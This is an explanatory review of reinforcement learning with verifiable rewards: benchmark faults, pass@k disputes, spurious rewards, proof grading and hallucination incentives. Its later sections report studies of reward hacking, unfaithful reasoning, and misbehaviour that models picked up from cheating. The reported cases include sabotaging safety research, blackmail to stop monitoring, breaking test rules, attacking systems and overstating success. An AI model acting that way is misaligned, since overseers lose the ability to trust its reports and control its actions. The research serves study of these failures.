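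They tested the three measures on 997 questions from GSM8K, 88 of which people had already identified as faulty. Each measure ranked many of the faulty questions near the top of its list, with few more further down, and the faulty questions near the top differed partly from one measure to another. Experts also reviewed the 50 most suspect questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those questions were faulty.

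Human review is still necessary because a test that covers two unrelated skills can produce negative correlations between sound questions. The method also can't detect a fault that affects every model equally. If the checker rejects every model's answer to a question, the results don't vary, so no correlation can be calculated.

A language model can do the first check for faulty questions. According to the Stanford AI Lab, OpenAI's o1 reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions, along with the reference answers and some sample responses, and 98% of the questions it called faulty were faulty. People found about 30 faulty questions among the 100. In roughly 28 of those, the fault lay in the automatic grading, not in the question or the reference answer. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K as a whole before the faulty questions were dealt with, and second afterwards.

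## What does a model learn from checkable answers?

RLVR usually raises a model's score when the checker is sound and the questions are the right difficulty. Researchers disagree about whether the training teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method popular in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes two models. R1, the finished product, learned from edited examples and reward models as well as checkable answers. R1-Zero is the cleaner experiment because DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that had only learned to predict text.

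The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer or working code and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. No part of the reward depended on the content of the reasoning. For the whole R1 project, DeepSeek lists about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

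Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, producing about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. The list contains fewer than half that many, so it probably doesn't match R1-Zero's data exactly.

On AIME 2024, R1-Zero's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and majority voting raised it further to 86.7%. It also scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, higher than the finished R1 (71.5%). Its answers grew longer throughout training, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. Part of the improvement came suddenly, late in training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. But R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it followed every instruction in only 46.6% of IFEval's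 prompts, compared with 83.3% for R1.

*Escaping the Verifier* (November 2025) calls RLVR the standard way to get strong step-by-step reasoning from a model. But R1-Zero's results don't establish where its reasoning came from. The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek suggests that this exposure lets the model produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning can then pick out the good ones.

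### Why the number of attempts matters

Most of the dispute turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each attempt, its average over N problems is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose model A has a 30% chance of solving each problem, while model B has a 90% chance on each problem in one half of the set and never solves the rest.

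| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

B is better for someone who gets one answer and can't check it, but A is better for someone with a reliable checker and at least two attempts.

If training turned A into B, the usual score would rise from 30% to 45% even though the model could no longer solve half the problems. On any single problem, a higher success rate raises pass@k for every k. So a model's pass@k curves from before and after training can cross only if it gets worse at some problems and better at others.

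### The crossing

Yue, Chen and colleagues (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and problems with pictures, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RLVR-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter Qwen model led its RLVR-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

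In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems, testing it during training on those problems and on 821 others from the same source.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
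| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by only 0.8 points, or about seven problems. Over the next 300 steps, single-attempt accuracy rose 3.2 points and pass@256 fell 4.4 points. By then the model was also doing much better on the training problems than on new ones, so part of the drop may come from training too long on a small set.

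In a comparison of six training algorithms, three ended with a higher pass@256 than the untrained model on the new problems, and all six did on MATH-500 (the 500-problem MATH test). The differences are tiny, but they also suggest that a crossing is not inevitable.

Yue and colleagues argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the untrained one. On AIME 2024, the untrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the untrained model had also solved. The untrained model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although this check covered only two problems.

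By contrast, a Qwen model of about the same size that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. Small models can therefore learn to solve more problems than they could at first. RLVR seems limited because a model practises only on solutions it already produces.

These experiments were much smaller than DeepSeek's. The 450 steps in the table used a far smaller model than R1-Zero and about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth as many. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond what it could do before training.

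### Longer training and sounder reasoning

A 2025 project called ProRL trained for longer. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper on pass@k, ProRL's developers argue that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps the trained model ahead. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, are more cautious, writing that ProRL's developers found new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. They also cite AceReason-Nemotron, which reported gains at up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting lead on recent programming problems. The programming result is useful evidence because code rarely passes a thorough set of tests by luck.

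Lucky guesses are a bigger problem in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues therefore count an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, a measure they call CoT-Pass@K (CoT is chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). They used another model to check the reasoning several times for each answer.

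They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO method. The untrained model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the new measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the untrained model soon found sound solutions too. The training did not help on Minerva, probably because it had used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

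Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. They assume that sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability α, and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share p of the answers have sound reasoning, the average reward is

$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$$

Sound reasoning gets a higher reward than this average, and unsound reasoning gets a lower one. For example, if α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and p is 0.3, the average reward is 0.41. GRPO then gives sound reasoning an average advantage of about +1.00 and unsound reasoning about −0.43, so training makes sound reasoning more common. If a shortcut reaches the right answer more often than sound reasoning does, training makes the shortcut more common for the same reason.

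This is a good argument that RLVR improves reasoning on the questions it trains on. It doesn't show that the reasoning is new, because the model has to produce some sound reasoning before training can reinforce it. The measured gap doesn't show that either, because an untrained model that reasons soundly once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of doing so within 1,024.

The two teams also disagree about how much guessing matters. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's correct answers to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. On the hardest AIME problems, they found one for five out of six. These are small samples, and GSM8K is much easier than AIME. But Wen and colleagues used a small judge model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, which may have rated reasoning in that style more highly.

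### Problems gained and problems lost

Work from 2026 has shifted the dispute by examining which problems a model becomes able or unable to solve, not only its average score. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) retested problems that a model had failed 256 times in a row. During training, some became solvable, both among problems like those used in training and in a separate test. As training continued, however, the model became unable to solve more and more of the problems it could solve before. These losses increasingly offset the gains, so the average can stay flat or fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems.

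Some of those gains would have appeared without any training. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 23% chance of solving the problem in the next 256. Luck is a weaker explanation for a second experiment, in which the researchers trained the model only on the hardest group of questions, apparently those it had failed in all eight attempts. Its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the untrained model's.

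*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) presents a theory that predicts the losses on borderline problems, where the untrained model has a correct approach but rarely uses it. If that approach produces a correct answer in 2% of attempts, a group of eight attempts will include no such answer 85% of the time. Training may settle on a wrong approach before it rewards the right one. The paper proposes a method to prevent these losses but doesn't claim that the method finds solutions the untrained model lacks.

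Newer evidence also supports the view that RLVR mostly affects reliability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Representing arithmetic errors is only a narrow part of reasoning, though, and a model could learn a better strategy for a problem without changing how it represents an addition error.

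Together, these results suggest that the strongest version of Yue and colleagues' claim, that the trained model solves nothing new, goes too far. They also support the concern behind it, since ordinary RLVR often makes a model lose solutions it used to find.

### Gains from random rewards

If training mainly brings out abilities a model already has, the reward might not need to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by replacing the correct reward with increasingly poor ones. The table shows how much each reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from its initial 49.4%.

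| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, for half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a LaTeX box | 13.8 |

Random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. This is puzzling because random rewards should encourage each habit as often as they discourage it, so their effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues at first left the mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect to GRPO's cap on how far an update can change a probability.

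Suppose the cap limits each change in a word's probability to 20% of its current value. A word at 90% can't reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, so the cap can block only decreases. Over many random updates, the word becomes more likely, so training can strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that training with a cap and random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

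One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math is writing its reasoning as Python code, although it cannot run the code. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random or wrong rewards, more than 90% of its answers contained code.

This habit explains only part of the gain. If every answer contained code, and answers with code stayed as accurate as before, the score would rise from 49.4% to 60.9%, or 11.5 points. Random rewards added 21.4 points, so the answers must also have improved in some other way.

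### Had Qwen seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had memorised the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue it. Given only the first 40% of one problem ("For how many positive integers n > 1 is"), a Qwen model wrote the rest of the question exactly, then solved it.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
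|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of problems that each model completed word for word. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems from only the first 60% of each question. It could not complete problems that appeared after its release, which is strong evidence that its training data included many of the older ones.

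Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic problems that could not have been in Qwen's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that contamination is the main reason random rewards seemed to work.

Shao and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. On AIME 2025, which was too recent for any of their models to have seen, correct rewards worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

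However, arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty. Even if the model has memorised nothing, a random reward might strengthen a habit that helps with competition problems but is useless for long sums. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that seem to switch a model from reasoning to recall. But its tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes that recall explains the improvement.

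Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when questions came in the standard chat format. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the models back to the scores they had without that format.

Contamination also affects the dispute over pass@k. A base model that has partly memorized a solution may reproduce it once in a few hundred attempts, which makes the model look more capable than it is. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that the trained model's advantage was largest on AIME 2025. But memorization is unlikely to fully explain why base models overtake trained ones at large k, because Yue and colleagues also saw this with Llama and on programming problems from late 2024 and early 2025.

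### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small Qwen model on a single problem, repeated thousands of times. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%.

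Another problem that worked well on its own is about the pressure of wind on a sail and comes down to finding the cube root of 2,048, which is 12.699. The stored answer is 12.8. Before training, the model gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%, so training rewarded a less accurate answer than the one the model usually gave. The model probably didn't learn much mathematics from this.

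When trained on either of these two problems, the model answered it almost perfectly within 100 steps, but its test scores kept improving long after that. Eventually its answers to the sail problem became a multilingual jumble that still contained the correct calculation, while its answers to test problems stayed readable. Wang and colleagues also raised the MATH-500 score by 27.4 points with no reward, using only a training term that encouraged more varied output. Part of the gain came from learning to put answers in the expected format, which they found was also true of training on the full set.

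*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training a model on one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve its results in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem written to combine several subjects did better still. One problem can't contain the knowledge that those tests require, so most of it must already be in the model.

These results show that a small model can make its first large jump in score with little training data. Many experiments measure only that jump, so they provide much less evidence about how a model later learns to solve harder problems. Large training sets may still be useful.

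### Which findings hold for other models?

Many of these experiments used Qwen models, which anyone can download and which are good at mathematics. The results for other model families vary.

| Finding | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards raise scores | Yes | Yes, usually by less | Yes, usually by less |
| The untrained model overtakes at high k | Yes | Yes, in the one model tested | Not part of the comparison |
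| Random or wrong rewards raise scores | Yes, mostly | Rarely | Not in 2025; in some runs in 2026 |
| One training problem is enough | Yes | Conflicting results | Mostly no |
| The model can complete MATH-500 problems | Often | Rarely | Not part of the comparison |

Wang and colleagues report that training on a single problem substantially improved a small Llama model. Shao and colleagues tried this method on several Llama and OLMo models and found that it usually had no effect.

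Random and wrong rewards occasionally help models other than Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, but not on the others. Llama almost never wrote code in its answers to those two kinds, so Qwen's habit of writing Python can't explain those gains.

OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training data, had shown no such effect in the 2025 experiments. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) repeated random-reward training on a version of OLMo 2 up to 32 times, changing only the random seed. A few runs improved greatly on GSM8K-style problems. One went from 18.5% to 86.5% in its last 100 steps, while another reached 86.0% and then fell to 22.5%. Most studies run each condition once or a few times, so they could easily miss an effect that appears in only some runs.

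Results varied with the training data, but the model also made large gains when trained on general-knowledge questions unrelated to mathematics, or on random tokens placed inside the usual template for mathematics questions. Random tokens without the template had almost no effect, so the template itself seems to have brought out an ability that the model already had.

The best run's score also depends on the checker. It scored 86.5% with a lenient checker that accepts the answer in any format, but zero with a strict one that requires the usual marker before the answer.

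Training with random rewards is therefore a useful control. If a new training method raises a Qwen model's score by 20 points, comparing it with random rewards can show how much of that gain depends on the rewards being correct. The comparison should cover several random seeds and more than one model family.

### Proofs of open problems

Models have now proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before, including the Erdős conjectures described earlier, so memory cannot explain these proofs. Whether such a proof counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the untrained model gets.

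Training that makes a model more reliable on short steps can lead to results that the original model would never reach in practice. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof 36% of the time. In a test with 256 attempts, the untrained model would almost certainly fail every time, so the proof would seem beyond its ability even though it could already do each step half the time.

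Nobody outside the companies can say how much of this success comes from verifiable rewards, because the developers have not published their full training recipes. A leading model's results may also come from more pretraining, imitation of good solutions, other kinds of reward, or many attempts at each problem. Separating these causes would require versions of the same model trained with and without verifiable rewards, and a record of each version's training data. Even Qwen2.5-32B, which anyone can download, does not come with such a record. Wen and colleagues could not tell whether it solved MATH-500 problems through skill or memorization.

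## What can a correct final answer hide?

A model that gives 408 as the answer to 17 × 24 may have multiplied correctly, made two mistakes that cancelled out, guessed, or found the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look. The checker accepts the answer in every case, so training reinforces whatever the model did.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

When every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, two points divide the circle into 2 regions, three into 4 and four into 8. A model that continues the doubling will get 16 regions for five points, which is correct. But the rule is false, because six points give at most 31 regions, not 32. On the five-point question, checking only the final answer gives the false rule the same reward as a real derivation. Someone marking the whole solution would see that it gives no reason why the number should double.

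Judges at mathematical olympiads mark whole solutions, with up to seven points for each problem. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) applied the same marking to language models' solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The prompt told the models that human judges would grade the proof and that a final answer alone would not be enough. Most of the models earned less than 5% of the marks, and the best earned about a quarter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, where only the final number counts. The USAMO is a harder competition, for students who did well in earlier rounds, so this comparison exaggerates the gap. Still, models that often found the right number were much worse at writing proofs.

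The weakness did not last. In July 2026, the news agency AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores for their AI systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A perfect score requires a complete argument for each of the six problems, so guessing the final answers would not have been enough.

Grading the proof catches false rules like the doubling one, and it can give partial credit for a good idea the model did not finish. But expert graders are expensive, so researchers want models to do the grading. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests this on attempts at the 2025 USAMO that experts had already marked. The paper's own grader, MABGrader, treats each possible mark as an option in a multi-armed bandit, a standard method for deciding which of several options to try next.

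Compared with the previous best system, MABGrader's agreement with the experts was 26.4% higher, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, and its grading error was 14% lower. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so giving 7 marks to a worthless proof counts 49 times as heavily as giving it 1. These relative improvements don't establish that the grader is good enough to supply a reward. A model trained against any such grader could also learn to write bad proofs that the grader accepts, as happened with checker models for short answers. Formal proofs in Lean avoid that problem, but they require translating everything into Lean.

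### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Suppose two models each know the answers to 150 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. One replies "I don't know" to the other 48 and scores 75.8%. The other guesses on those 48, gets 12 right and scores 81.8%. The second model gets the higher score even though it gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that any pass-or-fail test rewards guessing over abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right scores p on average. Abstaining always scores 0, so a guess with any chance of being right does better on average. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA, IFEval, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, where a model grades open-ended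 answers on a ten-point scale.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question's instructions, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns 0. Answering then pays on average only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying through by 1 − t turns the left side into p − t, so a model should answer exactly when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

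| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The table gives the average score for answering. Kalai and colleagues list the penalty for the 0.75 threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3, the cautious model in the GPQA example would keep its 150 points and the guesser would drop to 162 − 108 = 54. The American SAT also used to deduct marks for wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams have too.

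The penalty also changes what GRPO reinforces in training. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and produces one lucky right guess, five wrong guesses and two responses of "I don't know".

| Response | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Reward with a penalty of 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +2.12 |
| Wrong guess | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.71 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.71 |

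Training with the pass/fail reward discourages admitting ignorance exactly as much as giving a false answer. With the penalty, training encourages admitting ignorance, and the advantages of the six guesses sum to a negative number.

Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why hallucinations, meaning plausible falsehoods, persist after the training that should remove them. The falsehoods begin in pretraining, because a model can't infer an arbitrary fact from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but developers optimise for tests on which declining loses marks. A search engine doesn't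 remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better than declining when the search fails.

This is a good argument about incentives, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination the scoring causes. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the penalty. The remedy also works only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right.

Another approach is to train the model to state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give a probability q along with its answer, and subtract the squared error used for scoring forecasts from the usual reward:

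$$R = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that states 30% confidence gets an average reward of 0.09, while one that states 90% gets −0.27. When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is p², where p is the chance that the answer is right. A model therefore still gains by looking for the answer most likely to be right, and can't do better by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues report that this training made stated confidence considerably more accurate without reducing the number of right answers. Ordinary pass/fail training made it less accurate.

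However, a model's confidence can be accurate on average without helping its user decide which answers to trust. A model that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it reports 60% confidence in every answer.

### Reasoning that leaves out what drove the answer

A reader can inspect a reasoning model's written working, but the working may omit whatever actually produced the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often this happens in 12 open-weight models from nine developers. The March 2026 study used 498 multiple-choice questions, made up of all 198 from GPQA Diamond and 300 from MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. The method had four steps:

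1. The model answered each question without help.
2. It answered again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, which Young's program had picked at random.
3. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it.
4. For those cases, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

One of the six kinds of hint only changed the order of the options and rarely worked. The other five added text, such as a professor's opinion or a claim that the model had chosen the same option before. These changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 of 29,880 attempts, just over a third.

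The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often than small ones. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, compared with only 39% in an earlier study with less explicit hints, so the wording of the hint probably matters a great deal.

Young also used a second method, which searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three judge models. It gave an average of 82.6%, and the two methods' results differed sharply for some hints.

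| What the hint offered | Times it changed the answer | Acknowledged, by Sonnet's judgment | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer from a leaked key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

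Young concludes from Sonnet's judgments that models are least open about social pressure. But by the second method, a phrase search, models acknowledge the professor's opinion more often than any other hint. The search passes any reasoning that mentions the professor, while Sonnet judged whether the answer depended on the professor, which is a harder and more relevant question. The ranking of models is also less stable than Young suggests. Qwen3.5-27B comes first by the phrase search and seventh by Sonnet's judgment. By both methods, every model sometimes hid the influence.

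The final response is a much worse guide than the working. In a cruder comparison based on keywords, 12 models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final responses. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its final responses.

Young's hints all pointed to wrong options, so an answer check would normally catch a model that followed one. A right answer reached by following a hint would pass. Young cites a 2025 study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The study covers only one model and one kind of puzzle. If the pattern is general, though, a model's stated reasoning is least likely to reveal outside help when its answer is correct, and RLVR reinforces correct answers.

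### When learning to cheat spreads

In reward hacking, a model earns the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. On a coding task, for example, it may pass the tests without solving the problem, which makes its score misleading. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, found a more serious consequence.

MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged AI safety research, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training on one bad behaviour produces many others. A plausible explanation is that models have learned from human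 writing to associate cheating with bad intentions in general, so rewarding cheating also strengthens those intentions.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested several remedies. Rogero (2026) reviews them in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI. Further training on human preferences removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only chats would think the problem was solved.

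The most effective remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating counts as following instructions, and the wider misbehaviour mostly does not appear. Anthropic recommends this as one of several defences.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment independently with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution could not pass. They then tested whether the model would misbehave outside programming, for example by blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system or fabricating evidence against a colleague. Across five training runs, misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat. With an inoculation prompt, the model ended up about as well behaved as models that had never learned to cheat. Removing the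 weaknesses from the training tasks also prevented most of the harm.

They also tested whether a developer could inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model readily expressed this view and defended it in debate, but after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over the five ordinary runs. If the documents made no difference, the four highest scores of the nine would all come from the runs with documents only one time in 126. A model's stated view of cheating is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave after learning to cheat.

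The evidence for inoculation prompting is good but mixed. Another replication, cited by Jose and Stastny, found no measurable benefit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested a prompt of this kind on two small Qwen models, which cheated in nearly 100% of attempts during training and almost never once the prompt was removed. That is encouraging, but it measures only cheating, not the wider misbehaviour, and another prompt could bring the suppressed behaviour back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so a model may behave well in ordinary tests and badly when its context contains a trigger.

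### How common cheating was in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, where each task has rules about what the model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it tested tried to break those rules at least some of the time. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the number of models as five. On one task, which a configuration error had made impossible, a model was persistent enough to set off a security alert. AISI used another model to find the attempts. That model probably missed some, so the true rates may be higher.

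When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to the attempts, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Often their written reasoning did not discuss the cheating. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. A benchmark by the researcher Kunvar Thaman, which Rogero reviews, had somewhat more hopeful results. The reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of its cheating episodes, but a monitor would find no such rationale in the other 28%.

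Cheating has already made some capability estimates almost useless. The research group METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a person would need for a task that the model can complete half the time. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

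Rogero gives other examples. The coding company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, and the model classed 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's systems during a test, apparently to cheat on it. Cheating also occurs in ordinary use. The research organisation Transluce examined records of real coding sessions for models that exaggerated their success or weakened checks on their work, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe cases.

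These are mostly rates for particular models on particular tasks, and many of the tasks were unusually hard. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested leading coding models in November on new problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to obtain the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments where the answer did leak. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research also found that, as training went on, OpenAI's o3 model increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over a person's instructions when the two conflicted.

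It is less clear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no clear trend, and the studies in Rogero's review have conflicting results. Even at a constant rate, cheating would become more serious as models got better at it and at avoiding detection.

### What reduces cheating

Telling a model not to cheat does little. In a 2025 test by METR, a model cheated on 80% of its attempts at a task. The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only the methods the task's designer intended. These percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests small samples, so the increase may be due to chance.

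Training can make a large difference to how often a model cheats. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published results for 20 models on 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, and gives 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with models from OpenAI and Anthropic having the seven lowest rates. Training a capable agent therefore does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating. But Gui's results suggest that a model that rarely cheats on ordinary tasks might still cheat on much harder ones.

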